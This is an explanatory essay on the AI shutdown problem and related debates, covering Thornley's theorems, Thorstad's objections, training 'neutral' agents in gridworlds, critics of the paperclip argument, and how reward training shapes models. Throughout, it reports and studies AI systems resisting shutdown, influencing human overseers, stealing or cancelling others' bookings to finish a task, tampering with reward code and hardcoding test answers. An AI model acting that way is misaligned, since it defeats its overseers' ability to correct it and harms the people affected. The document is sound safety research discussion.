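The robot in the off-switch game can defer to a human. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of an off-switch game, and notes that the problem's standard setup leaves out the option to defer. In Thornley's 2024 version of the problem, the agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it.

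Thornley's first theorem is that an agent that prefers what will happen if the shutdown button is not pressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers what will happen if it is pressed will try to cause the press. The proof identifies six conditions that this obvious-sounding result depends on: the agent thinks at least one step ahead; if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C; extra options do not change its preferences between the old ones; it prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better; it doesn't mind trading one outcome for another that it likes equally; and it has no objection to tampering with the button in itself. Earlier results by Soares and colleagues covered only agents that act like expected utility maximisers.

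The first theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, so Thornley's second theorem limits how often a useful agent could lack one. It adds the condition that the agent's preferences are *complete*, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or regards them as exactly equal. His example is an agent that discovers facts, finding between 0 and 5 in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 4, it must therefore prefer a long run with 5 facts to that short run. By the same reasoning, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence when it shuts down.

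Tampering also takes time and energy, which the agent could spend on finding facts. Thornley's third theorem implies that this will not reliably deter a patient agent. If the agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, it will give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. More patient agents will give up more. Designers could make the agent impatient, but it would then be of little use for long projects.

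Thornley wants designers to use the theorems as a checklist. To be sure that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone, they have to be sure that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. The natural candidate is the condition about tampering, since designers could train the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley worries that an agent trained not to block the button might still mislead people, threaten them or build a decoy button, because it has learned to avoid only particular tricks. Or it might dislike all tampering, but too weakly to resist an unusually good opportunity. He thinks nobody understands AI systems well enough to rule out either possibility.

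### What a request to stop changes

Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that Thornley's theorem describes an agent whom nobody has asked to stop, though it does not dispute the proof. The paper gives the example of Thorstad's dog, who picks up something foul on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but he drops it when Thorstad tells him to. His preference given the request differs from his preference without it.

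Thorstad argues that a request to shut down also changes an AI agent's beliefs. People rarely issue an urgent order to shut down without a reason, so the order is evidence that continuing could be disastrous. Suppose an agent thinks that continuing is worth 10, except for a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster worth −5,000. The expected utility of continuing is about 5, so the agent would rather continue. If an emphatic request raises the chance of disaster to 1 per cent, the expected utility falls to about −40 and the agent does better to shut down. It does not need to dislike tampering to reach this decision. Thorstad takes this to be the lesson of the off-switch game.

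A request can also change what the agent prefers, even if its predictions stay the same. An agent that cares about people's wishes may be indifferent between pressing a button and guarding it when nobody has asked for either. Once somebody asks it to stop, guarding the button means defying them. Such an agent violates Thornley's condition about tampering because it respects people, without needing to be trained to have a special aversion to buttons.

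Both replies assume an agent that minds disasters or cares about people's wishes. A paperclip maximiser would learn from a request only that people object and that somebody will probably press the button soon, which is a reason to hurry. Thorstad recognises this, but thinks anyone who relies on it needs to argue that AI agents will be badly confused about what people want, or will hardly care, even after being told emphatically. That is a much stronger claim than that agents will sometimes do things we dislike. Thorstad illustrates the difference with his dog, who is not perfectly obedient, but "he will not eat me."

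The two philosophers are partly answering different questions. Thorstad asks whether the theorem gives us good reason to expect an agent to resist shutdown when carrying on would permanently ruin humanity's future, and he is right that it does not do so by itself. Thornley asks what would make us confident that an agent will never resist, and knowing that it usually respects shutdown requests is not enough. Thorstad also does not count all resistance as part of the problem, because he thinks the right behaviour depends on the circumstances. For example, he allows that an agent might be right to encourage people to shut it down if it is about to cause a catastrophe.

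The dispute then depends on what agents learn from training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) attempts a proof about an agent that has learned to behave perfectly in every situation it met in training. Many different reward functions would produce that behaviour, and the proof treats all of them as equally likely to be the one the agent has learned. The agent then meets a new situation where it can shut down or go somewhere else it has never been.

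Suppose an agent gets 5 points once for shutting down, or 0.4 points for each visit to a certain room. If later visits count for less, so that staying in the room is worth ten visits now, the room is worth 4 points and shutting down is best. Swapping the two rewards makes the room worth 50 points and shutdown worth 0.4, so staying is best. The same swap turns every reward function that favours shutdown into an equally likely one that favours staying, so shutdown can be best for at most half of them. With nine such rooms, it can be best for at most one in ten.

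Thorstad finds the assumption of equal likelihood implausible. He imagines that you come across an unattended pet albino snake. Although this has never happened to you, you will almost certainly walk away, because you have learned not to steal. You could also kill the snake or use it to frighten children, but having these options hardly reduces the chance that you will walk away. Under Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, they would reduce it considerably, because nothing an agent learned about goats and garden snakes in training would carry over to albino snakes. Thorstad points out that leading AI systems do carry such lessons over, though imperfectly. He objects similarly to the shuffled rewards of Turner and colleagues.

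This criticism is convincing for language models, which carry over what they learned in training to new situations. It does not settle whether they carry over the right lesson about shutdown. Thorstad agrees that this may be a real concern, because current training may include few requests to stop, and that it would be sensible to add many more. Krakovna and Kramar do not claim that the situations in their theorem are common or would lead to catastrophe.

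### An agent with no preference about when it stops

Thornley's own solution is to drop the condition that preferences are complete. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories of equal length, where a history is everything the agent does and everything that happens up to its shutdown. The agent can prefer whichever of two equally long histories has more paperclips, or more money in its owner's account. It has no preference between histories of different lengths, which Thornley defines as choosing between them at random.

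Lacking a preference between two options differs from considering them equally good. Thornley might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No utility function can represent this, because pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint. The fact-finding agent could similarly lack a preference in all 36 pairs of short and long runs, while preferring more facts to fewer among runs of the same length.

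Thornley argues that such an agent need not choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because every real-world action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. The agent is choosing between gambles that cover the same possible shutdown times, and it can have preferences between those gambles. He also expects competent agents not to give anything up to change the odds of outcomes they have no preference between. If you would happily take any flavour on a wheel at an ice cream shop, you wouldn't bribe the seller to bias the spin.

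He applies this to an agent that cares only about paperclips. If the agent resists shutdown, it makes one fewer paperclip at the start but raises the chance of a late shutdown from 10 to 90 per cent.

| | If shutdown is early | If shutdown is late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 clip (90% chance) | 3 clips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 clips (10% chance) | 2 clips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

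An ordinary maximiser compares the average number of paperclips each option yields, and resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown yields one more clip than resisting, whether shutdown is early or late, so the agent allows it even though its only goal is to make paperclips. It will let people switch it off even if its goals are quite wrong.

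Under some further conditions, Thornley proves that the agent maximises expected utility as if it could not affect its chance of being shut down at any time. Armstrong's indifferent agent behaves as if it will never be shut down. Thornley's agent can make sensible long-term plans without wasting effort on projects that it will probably be shut down before finishing. For example, it can pass up $1 today for $3 tomorrow if it will probably still be running then.

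The argument works only if the agent must give something up to resist shutdown. If the most convenient place for its paperclip factory were on top of the only shutdown button, the agent would lose nothing by building there, but people would no longer be able to reach the button. Thornley calls this accidental resistance and suggests installing several buttons so that the agent is very unlikely to cover them all by chance.

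A stranger exception involves agents that can commit in advance to resisting shutdown. Suppose an agent has $2 and is waiting for a coin toss. After heads, it earns nothing more but runs until the later shutdown. After tails, it will probably be shut down early, but it earns another $3 if it survives. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown after tails. The robot raises the average payoff of the histories that end in the later shutdown from $2.50 to $3.33, because more of them now include the extra $3. Histories that end in early shutdown are worth $2 either way, so the agent builds the robot if it is free. If the robot costs $1, it lowers the average payoff of both kinds of history, and the agent does not build it. Thornley expects such commitments to take resources in practice, and thinks that an agent choosing the way that takes the fewest will usually not bother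 to hide it.

### Tests in gridworlds

Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents in this way in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026). The agents moved around small grids collecting coins before a fixed shutdown time. Each grid had a button that delayed the shutdown, sometimes giving the agent time to reach a more valuable coin. An earlier study had used a single grid, but the team trained these agents on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones.

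The agent plays the same grid 32 times without remembering its earlier attempts. Its reward shrinks when it repeatedly chooses the same length. Its reward for a coin of value c is

0.9^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where i is the number of the current attempt, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the long one in all of its first four attempts. On the fifth, another long run multiplies its reward by 0.9² = 0.81, and a short run multiplies it by 0.9⁻² = 1.23. Since the agent cannot remember which length is due, the best it can do is choose at random each time and then collect as much as it can.

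Cullen and colleagues measured *neutrality*, which with two lengths is 1 if the agent chooses each with equal probability and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They also measured *usefulness*, the share of the coins available at the chosen length that the agent collected. Agents with ordinary training scored 0 for neutrality and 0.67 or 0.64 for usefulness, depending on the learning algorithm. Agents with the new training scored about 0.75 or 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness with both algorithms. The improvement in usefulness was a surprise, and Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing lengths at random stopped the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

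They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on grids described in words. In 1,000 new cases, the ordinary version always delayed its shutdown and took the larger coin. The neutral version did this in 436 cases. In the other 564, it did not delay the shutdown and took the smaller coin, the best it could reach.

The final test gave the models a chance to influence a human overseer, which would increase their expected reward but reduce human oversight. The ordinary models did so in 91 per cent of 100 cases and the neutral ones in 47 per cent. Despite this large reduction, Thornley's theory implies that a neutral agent should never do it, because the other option gave a higher reward for any given length. The models may have learned to choose at random whenever shutdown was involved, without learning the broader principle that Thornley hopes will follow. Cullen and colleagues plan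 to test whether agents trained in this way act on that principle when outcomes are uncertain.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad's last objection is that this training makes agents worse at their jobs. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before its normal shutdown, or press the delay button and collect one worth 4. An ordinary agent always gets 4, while a perfectly neutral one averages 3. Both receive full marks for usefulness because the measure only compares runs of the same length. If the larger coin were worth 400, the neutral agent would average 201 and still receive full marks. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the everyday meaning of "useful", which would be closer to the number of coins the agent can expect to collect.

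Thorstad compares the agent to a man who argues that he should not pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he has kept the money. The man forgets that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had already discussed a similar case, in which a stranger offers to protect a parked car for $10. The driver should pay if this makes a smashed windscreen much less likely, because they would rather have an intact windscreen and be $10 poorer than have a smashed one and keep the money. Thornley's agent has no corresponding preference for a long history over a short one, so it is not making the mistake the driver would make by refusing to pay.

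This defends the agent's reasoning but not the agent's usefulness to its owner, who often does prefer the long history. Thornley himself gives an example. An agent can earn its owner $1 honestly or steal $2, and if it is still running at the next step, it will earn another $100. The chance of that is 99 per cent if it works honestly and 1 per cent if it steals. Honest work earns $100 on average and theft earns $3, but the agent steals because theft yields an extra dollar whether shutdown comes early or late.

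Thornley answers that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid theft, which they could not do with an agent that resisted. This works for mistakes that people notice and can repair. It is less reassuring if the agent's first reckless act does serious harm, because the prospect of shutdown will not deter the agent.

The loss in performance also arises in fewer situations than the coin example suggests. Thornley counts only the arrival of a particular signal as shutdown, so his agent can still take care not to break down. He imagines a robot that collects rubbish and will receive the signal at the fifth step whatever it does. If it crosses a busy road at once, it has an even chance of doing four units of work or being wrecked and doing none, an average of two. If it waits for a gap in the traffic, it does three units for certain, so it waits. The loss comes from situations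 where the agent's actions affect whether people send the signal, including when it could earn their trust through honest work.

Thornley presents the proposal as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to give an agent the right goals and also fail to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Thorstad thinks that pessimism about those first two defences can lead developers to accept a large loss of performance that may be unnecessary. How much performance is worth giving up depends on how often trained agents would otherwise resist shutdown, and none of the theorems can establish that frequency.

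## Whether an intelligent device would misunderstand its instruction

Thorstad thought that anyone who expects an AI agent to defy an emphatic request to stop has to argue either that it will badly misunderstand what people want or that it will hardly care. Many critics find such a misunderstanding impossible to believe. They think a machine clever enough to take over the world would surely know that Mickey did not want a flood and that the factory's owner did not want a planet made of paperclips.

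In *We're told to fear robots*, published in Popular Science in 2018, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that the paperclip story refutes itself. It requires people who are brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI that can work out how to rewire brains but wreaks havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". He says a robot would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it only in a television comedy, because working out what a speaker intends is part of intelligence and not an extra that engineers might forget to install.

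Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, focused more on the designers. The transcript *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records his 2019 exchange with Russell about the coffee robot. LeCun said that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards, and rather incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding more later. He said that cars without brakes would kill people too, but nobody would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes.

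In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses Russell's example of a superintelligent climate controller that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by getting rid of all the people. She replies that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgement, and that these would temper the machine's pursuit of its objective. Her 2021 paper *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* cites research suggesting that human thought depends on the body and the emotions, and that even abstract concepts build on physical experience. She concludes that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a "pure rationality" that engineers could separate from the body and emotions and give any goal they liked.

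Pinker's machine would know what its owner meant, LeCun's designers would limit what their machine could do, and Mitchell's machine would have values that stopped it from wanting the flood. Knowing what the owner meant gives the least protection, because a machine might know this and carry on anyway.

### Knowing what the owner meant and acting on it

Decision theory keeps these two things apart. What an agent understands about its owner affects the probabilities it assigns, while what it cares about is in its utility function. Suppose a factory owner asks for paperclips without giving a number. He might want only 100, or as many as possible. A "clip-counter" scores one point per clip, so making 1,000 is worth 1,000 to it whatever he meant. A "helper" scores by how well the result suits him:

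| What the owner wanted | Helper makes 100 | Helper makes 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 clips | 10 | −10 |
| As many as possible | 2 | 10 |

If p is the probability that the owner wanted 100 clips, making 100 is worth 2 + 8p to the helper and making 1,000 is worth 10 − 20p. The helper therefore stops at 100 if p is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Suppose the owner then mentions that he has one small drawer to keep the clips in. Both machines correctly conclude that he almost certainly wanted 100, and the helper stops there. The clip-counter understands him just as well, but it uses what it has learned only to predict that he will object when he sees the pile, which gives it a reason to hide it.

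This reply uses a premise from Pinker's own article, that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He uses it to show that a clever machine need not want to dominate anyone, but it also implies that the machine need not want to do what its owner meant. He also says that intelligence includes choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, but that only helps if the machine has the right goals to balance. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes him as calling a machine that pursued paperclips and ignored everything else "artificially stupid", but that label doesn't make the machine any less dangerous.

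Pinker's point about testing is better. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he writes that death rates from accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95 per cent since the early twentieth century, largely because engineers and governments learned from accidents. He finds it odd to think that the same societies would hand control of the physical world to an untested machine. Testing should work well on a machine that misunderstands its instruction, since its mistakes will show up in the tests. It is less reliable with a machine that understands but doesn't care, because that machine can also work out what the testers hope to see.

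During the debate, LeCun cited Facebook as an example of how quickly designers can correct an objective. He said it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell answered that this proved his own point, because competent people had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. Both men were right, since Facebook chose a bad objective and later replaced it. But its software could not notice or prevent the change, so the episode is weak evidence about correcting a machine that could.

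### Müller and Cannon's two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, suspect that the argument for danger changes the meaning of "intelligence" halfway through. They reconstruct it from two premises:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would then be unable to control it.
2. The orthogonality thesis holds, so such an AI could have almost any goal.

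Müller and Cannon think the premise about control is plausible only if intelligence is *general*, covering everything human minds can do, including reflecting on goals and revising them. They think the premise about goals is plausible only if intelligence is *instrumental*, meaning skill at reaching whatever goal one already has. A chess program has a lot of instrumental intelligence but no information about anything beyond the board, so it threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to consider the wider world. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could do that would be unable to reflect on its goal as well.

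Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who fear such machines expect it to realise that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. Yet they never expect it to conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon write that the line between what the program is and isn't expected to realise "seems to be arbitrary".

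In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström grants that the program could consider every one of these thoughts, but argues that it would not have to accept them all. Greater intelligence, for example, makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If the program's only measure of importance is how many games it wins, nothing is more important than winning by that measure. Its critics may use another measure, such as the Ten Commandments. The program could easily work out that killing everyone would break them and still have no reason not to do it.

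He treats reflection on goals in the same way. A paperclip maximiser that wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead can judge the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would produce, so it would normally keep its own. It would change its goal if a more powerful AI offered to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips in return, and threatened to destroy the maximiser if it refused.

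One of Müller and Cannon's own illustrations supports him. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who follows orders, and general intelligence to an army's general, who keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The general sees much further than the soldier, but this changes only her plan. She gives up the battle because her final goal is still to win the war.

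Häggström admits that his reply would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels it to act on them. He also admits that his reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal, such as making paperclips. Müller and Cannon accept that a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation, but they think anyone who relies on this needs to defend it. Even a machine that followed objective morality might not spare humanity. Häggström recalls Bostrom's suggestion that if morality demanded as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence would have reason to replace people with matter arranged to produce pleasure more efficiently.

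Mitchell's objection is an empirical claim about how minds develop and doesn't depend on moral truths. She says of it, "I can't prove it". Her evidence comes from humans, whose intelligence evolved for living in groups, and it is not obvious how much of it applies to machines with a different history. In 2026 she wrote in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that a language model has no body, no conception of itself and no desires of its own. She also notes there that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped people to solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. Great ability in at least some fields evidently does not require a humanlike emotional life. Mitchell can answer that these systems still lack general intelligence, but a machine can do a lot of damage without it. She seems to accept something close to this. According to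 Towards Data Science's *Existential risk from AI*, she agreed that an AI could pose a serious risk by finding dangerously creative ways to reach its goals, although she does not think existential risk is worth worrying about.

### A lawyer, a bored employee and an addict

People often understand an instruction but don't follow its spirit. A lawyer looking for a loophole in a tax law usually knows what the legislators intended, and the better she understands their intent, the more easily she can find places where their wording falls short of it. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, made a similar comparison when he summarised Russell's worry in the debate with LeCun. He said that a powerful AI might exploit any gap between its objective and human values, just as very powerful corporations often act legally but immorally.

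The lawyer is loyal to her client, though. She interprets her client's wishes generously and the law as narrowly as she can. A machine could be loyal to its owner in the same way and treat what everybody else wants as an obstacle. Making it understand its owner better would not help the other people.

A bored shop assistant shows a different kind of indifference. His manager tells him to tidy the shelves, and he knows she wants customers to be able to find things. He pulls a few tins to the front so that the shelves look full, then goes back to his phone. He understands what she meant and doesn't care, but he gladly stops when she tells him to go home. So a device that doesn't care what its owner meant would not produce an endless flood unless it also had a goal of its own that gave it a reason to continue.

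Häggström gives the example of a heroin addict who robs his poor old mother of her welfare money to buy his next shot. The man knows what she would want and probably knows that robbing her is wrong, but he does it anyway. Häggström considers such a man one of the closest human approximations to the paperclip maximiser's dedication, but the two are still not very close. Many addicts also want to quit, which gives the people around them something to appeal to, and addiction tends to damage the patient planning that taking over the world would require. The example shows that someone can understand what others want and still disregard it, but it does not show that anyone is likely to build a highly competent machine that behaves this way.

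### Bostrom's sentence about what the AI understands

Bostrom had already drawn the distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). In one of his examples, programmers give an AI the final goal of making people happy, and it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", he writes, but its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant when they coded that goal.

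After language models became good at following conversations, some readers cited this passage as a failed prediction. They took Bostrom to assume that an AI would not understand its instructions until it was superintelligent, whereas chatbots understood them long before that. This reading baffled others, because Bostrom plainly writes in the passage that the AI does understand.

Bostrom and his critics are considering different moments in the AI's life. Bostrom's sentence describes the finished machine, which understands its programmers but is not motivated by what they meant. His critics focus on the earlier moment when the programmers give the AI a goal. If it had already understood what they meant by happiness, they could have tried to use that understanding to set the goal, instead of writing code that got it wrong. The critics have a real point, because Bostrom's example does seem to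 assume that the programmers couldn't do this, although that assumption is inferred from the passage and not stated in the sentence. But a machine that has the right idea of happiness will not necessarily pursue that idea, and the programmers would still have to find a way to make it do so.

### Machines that can read an instruction in context

Mitchell's 2022 Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, gives a good example of how things used to be. A programmer wanted his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to stop bumping into the furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper, and the Roomba learned to drive backwards. The reward was its only information about what he wanted, and he had not included a penalty for collisions at the back.

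Mitchell also remembers an old computer with a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", which guessed what she had intended when she mistyped something. Language models can infer the intent behind whole requests. Someone who asks one to plan how a robot should fill a cauldron does not need to add that the workshop should stay dry, because the model was trained on a great deal of text by people who would want the same.

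A real part of the old worry goes away if a machine can infer most of what people want. Soares's list of penalties for the broom could not work because nobody could ever finish it. Mitchell quotes Russell's claim that catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people with "an imperfect ability to specify human preferences completely and correctly". That claim is much less persuasive if the machine can fill in most of the preferences itself. Developers can also ask one model to judge whether another has kept to the spirit of a request.

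Some people who worry about AI reply that they were never concerned about the wording. The forum post *the flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* argues that nobody knows how to give an AI the values they want, so however precisely people ask for ten paperclips, they will get a massacre. This is false of present systems, since people regularly ask language models for small favours and get them. But a more careful version of the claim predates chatbots. Soares told an interviewer in Nautilus' *Scary AI Is More “Fantasia” Than “Terminator”* (2018) that even if people knew exactly which goal to give a very capable system, they would not know how to point it at that goal, and that he considered this the more important problem. Like Yudkowsky, he compared this to evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who use birth control.

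The claim that the worry was *always* about motivation is still exaggerated. In the same interview, Soares explains the danger with *Fantasia*, where Mickey gets into trouble because he can't specify everything he cares about. Soares was worried about specification as well as motivation, and language models have reduced the worry about specification.

The way developers train language models explains how a model can understand a request better than its behaviour suggests. A model learns most of what it knows about people's meaning by predicting text. Developers then adjust its behaviour with further training. As Mitchell describes, this might involve human workers choosing the best of several responses. Those workers can reward only what they notice. If a confident answer looks better to them than an honest admission of failure, the training favours the confident answer, even if the model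 has enough information to tell which one they would really want.

### Raghavan and Schneier's genies

In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan argue that AI agents have turned the old stories about genies into an engineering problem. They describe two ways an agent can go wrong. A Dionysus genie, named after the god who granted King Midas his wish, interprets a request in a way its owner never meant. Asked to deal with spam calls, it might change the owner's phone number. A golem genie understands the request but disregards everything else in carrying it out. Asked for a ticket to a popular concert, it might pose as millions of buyers and crowd out everyone else in the queue. An agent can make both mistakes in the same task.

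The proposed "Genie coefficient" would measure the gap between what a user asked for, as a reasonable person would understand it, and what the agent did. Testers would put agents in isolated copies of real systems, give them opportunities to take shortcuts, and score the two kinds of failure separately and together. They would also have to check that the agent did the job, since otherwise it could get a perfect score by refusing everything or asking endless questions.

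*AIs as Modern Genies*, a September 2026 essay in the legal publication Lawfare, returns to the subject. It contrasts traditional software, which usually fails by freezing or crashing, with AI agents, which increasingly fail by continuing to do things their owners don't want. It cites real cases, such as an agent that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's bookings, and imagined ones, such as an insurer's AI agent that clears a backlog of claims by denying them all. Each agent completes its task, so a test that measures only completion would count it as a success.

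The essay argues that AI goes wrong because it cannot yet grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible, including caveats that any ordinary person would know. There is some evidence for this. Mitchell reports that several models did dramatically worse on a sum about picking kiwis when researchers at Apple added the irrelevant remark that five of the kiwis were rather small. However, that work dates from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since. The essay's examples also fit the other explanation equally well. The insurance agent might not realise that the company wants fair decisions, or it might realise this and deny the claims anyway because its training rewarded empty queues.

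Testers could begin to tell these apart by describing the shortcut to the same model in a separate conversation and asking whether the owner would approve. If it answers yes, it has misunderstood what people want, and Raghavan and Schneier are right about that case. If it answers no but still takes the shortcut when doing the job itself, teaching it more about human customs is unlikely to fix the problem. It may not care whether the owner would approve, or it may never consider the question while working. In the latter case, a reminder to check with the owner before doing anything drastic might be enough.

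## Whether language models pursue a single goal

An AI agent that disregards its owner's wishes may be pursuing some other goal, or it may have no steady goal at all. The thought experiments assume a steady goal. Soares's broom uses the same score to decide whether to fetch each bucket, and the paperclip maximiser's goal never changes. The arguments about endless improvement and resistance to shutdown both depend on this assumption. A broom whose goal concerned the cauldron at nine o'clock and the bookshelves at ten would have little reason to protect its off switch for either goal.

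Critics doubt that language models have such a goal, mainly because of how developers make them.

### How developers make a language model

A language model first learns to predict text. Training software gives it a passage such as "the apprentice filled the bucket with", and the model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word, perhaps "water", more probable. After an enormous number of adjustments, the model can continue almost any text, including a letter by a miser or a saint. This stage doesn't reward the model for changing the world, because the software scores each prediction against existing text.

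Developers then train the model on human preferences. People compare its answers, and the software makes the kind they prefer more likely. More recently, developers have added training on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The model makes many attempts, and the software strengthens whatever produced the successful ones. This training by numerical reward is called *reinforcement learning*.

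Salib and Goldstein (2025) emphasise the text-prediction stage most in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, an essay for AI Frontiers. In the classic arguments, an AI's goal is a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. Salib and Goldstein reply that a model that learned by imitating people should have goals roughly like theirs rather than random ones. The classic arguments also imply that AIs should maximise more as they reason better, yet language models have become excellent reasoners without seeming to maximise anything. Salib and Goldstein find it hard to imagine Claude 4 or GPT-5 neurotically counting and recounting the paperclips it had fetched for a user and consuming the world in the process. Experimenters have since tested language models for runaway behaviour, however.

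This is good evidence against the idea that any sufficiently capable machine becomes a maximiser. Salib and Goldstein think it also seems to refute worries about instrumental convergence, but that goes too far. The instrumental convergence thesis is about agents that choose means to a final goal, so a system without a final goal is not evidence for or against it.

They are less reassuring about training on tasks, which resembles the method that produced AlphaZero, a board-game program whose strategies people often find alien. Such training could make a model's goals less like human ones. Human-like goals are not necessarily safe either, since people fight each other over scarce resources and might fight AIs over them too.

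### What reward does to a model

Alex Turner, who co-wrote the theorems about power-seeking, argued in 2022 that a model trained by reward need not end up seeking reward. Reward is a number that determines which of the model's habits the training software strengthens.

Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing information about rubbish and bins at that moment, so the press strengthens habits concerning them. The robot may later discover the button, but it has no reason to seize it, because no earlier press strengthened a plan to seize it. By the same argument, a machine rewarded for every paperclip might learn to bend wire and refill the hopper without ever acquiring the goal of maximising the number of paperclips.

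Turner's claim covers methods that adjust behaviour directly, and he accepts that some idealised agents would maximise reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning methods.

Turner has since withdrawn part of his argument. He had assumed that a system would have learned nothing about reward early in its training. But a language model learns about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so it may produce reasoning about how to score well, which training can then strengthen. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect it to arise from ordinary training. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude tampered with its own reward program in 8 of about 33,000 trials. Models often cheat by writing a test's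 expected answers into their code, but Turner regards this as finding an unintended solution rather than pursuing reward itself.

If Turner is right, developers who reward paperclips will not automatically get a paperclip maximiser. This is a problem for Bostrom's factory manager, which has exactly the goal its programmers specified, but not for Yudkowsky's version, in which the machine acquires a goal that merely correlated with success in training. Turner makes the same comparison with evolution as Yudkowsky.

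Some simpler systems do seem to pursue a single score. Reinforcement learning once produced a boat-racing program that circled the same few targets for points and never finished the race. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mention this example in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They agree that training on one objective over a long period is notorious for such results, but they expect agents built this way to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. A robot told to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important.

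Narayanan and Kapoor call the paperclip maximiser a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements showed which. The risk of nuclear war is different, because it depends on events that have not happened yet.

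AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes one of their premises, that advanced AI will spread slowly. If companies hand important work to AI quickly, there will be less time for small failures to expose a bad design. Still, the comparison with the asteroid suggests that a sensible next step is to measure how trained models fail.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

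Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to do this as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They wanted to know whether models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. Their method is to give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is again the scatter around that average. They then define

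incoherence = variance / error

which is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose two brooms are each supposed to pour 10 litres, and each makes four attempts.

| | Litres poured | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broom A | 13, 13, 15, 15 | 14 | 16 | 1 | 17 | 0.06 |
| Broom B | 7, 7, 15, 15 | 11 | 1 | 16 | 17 | 0.94 |

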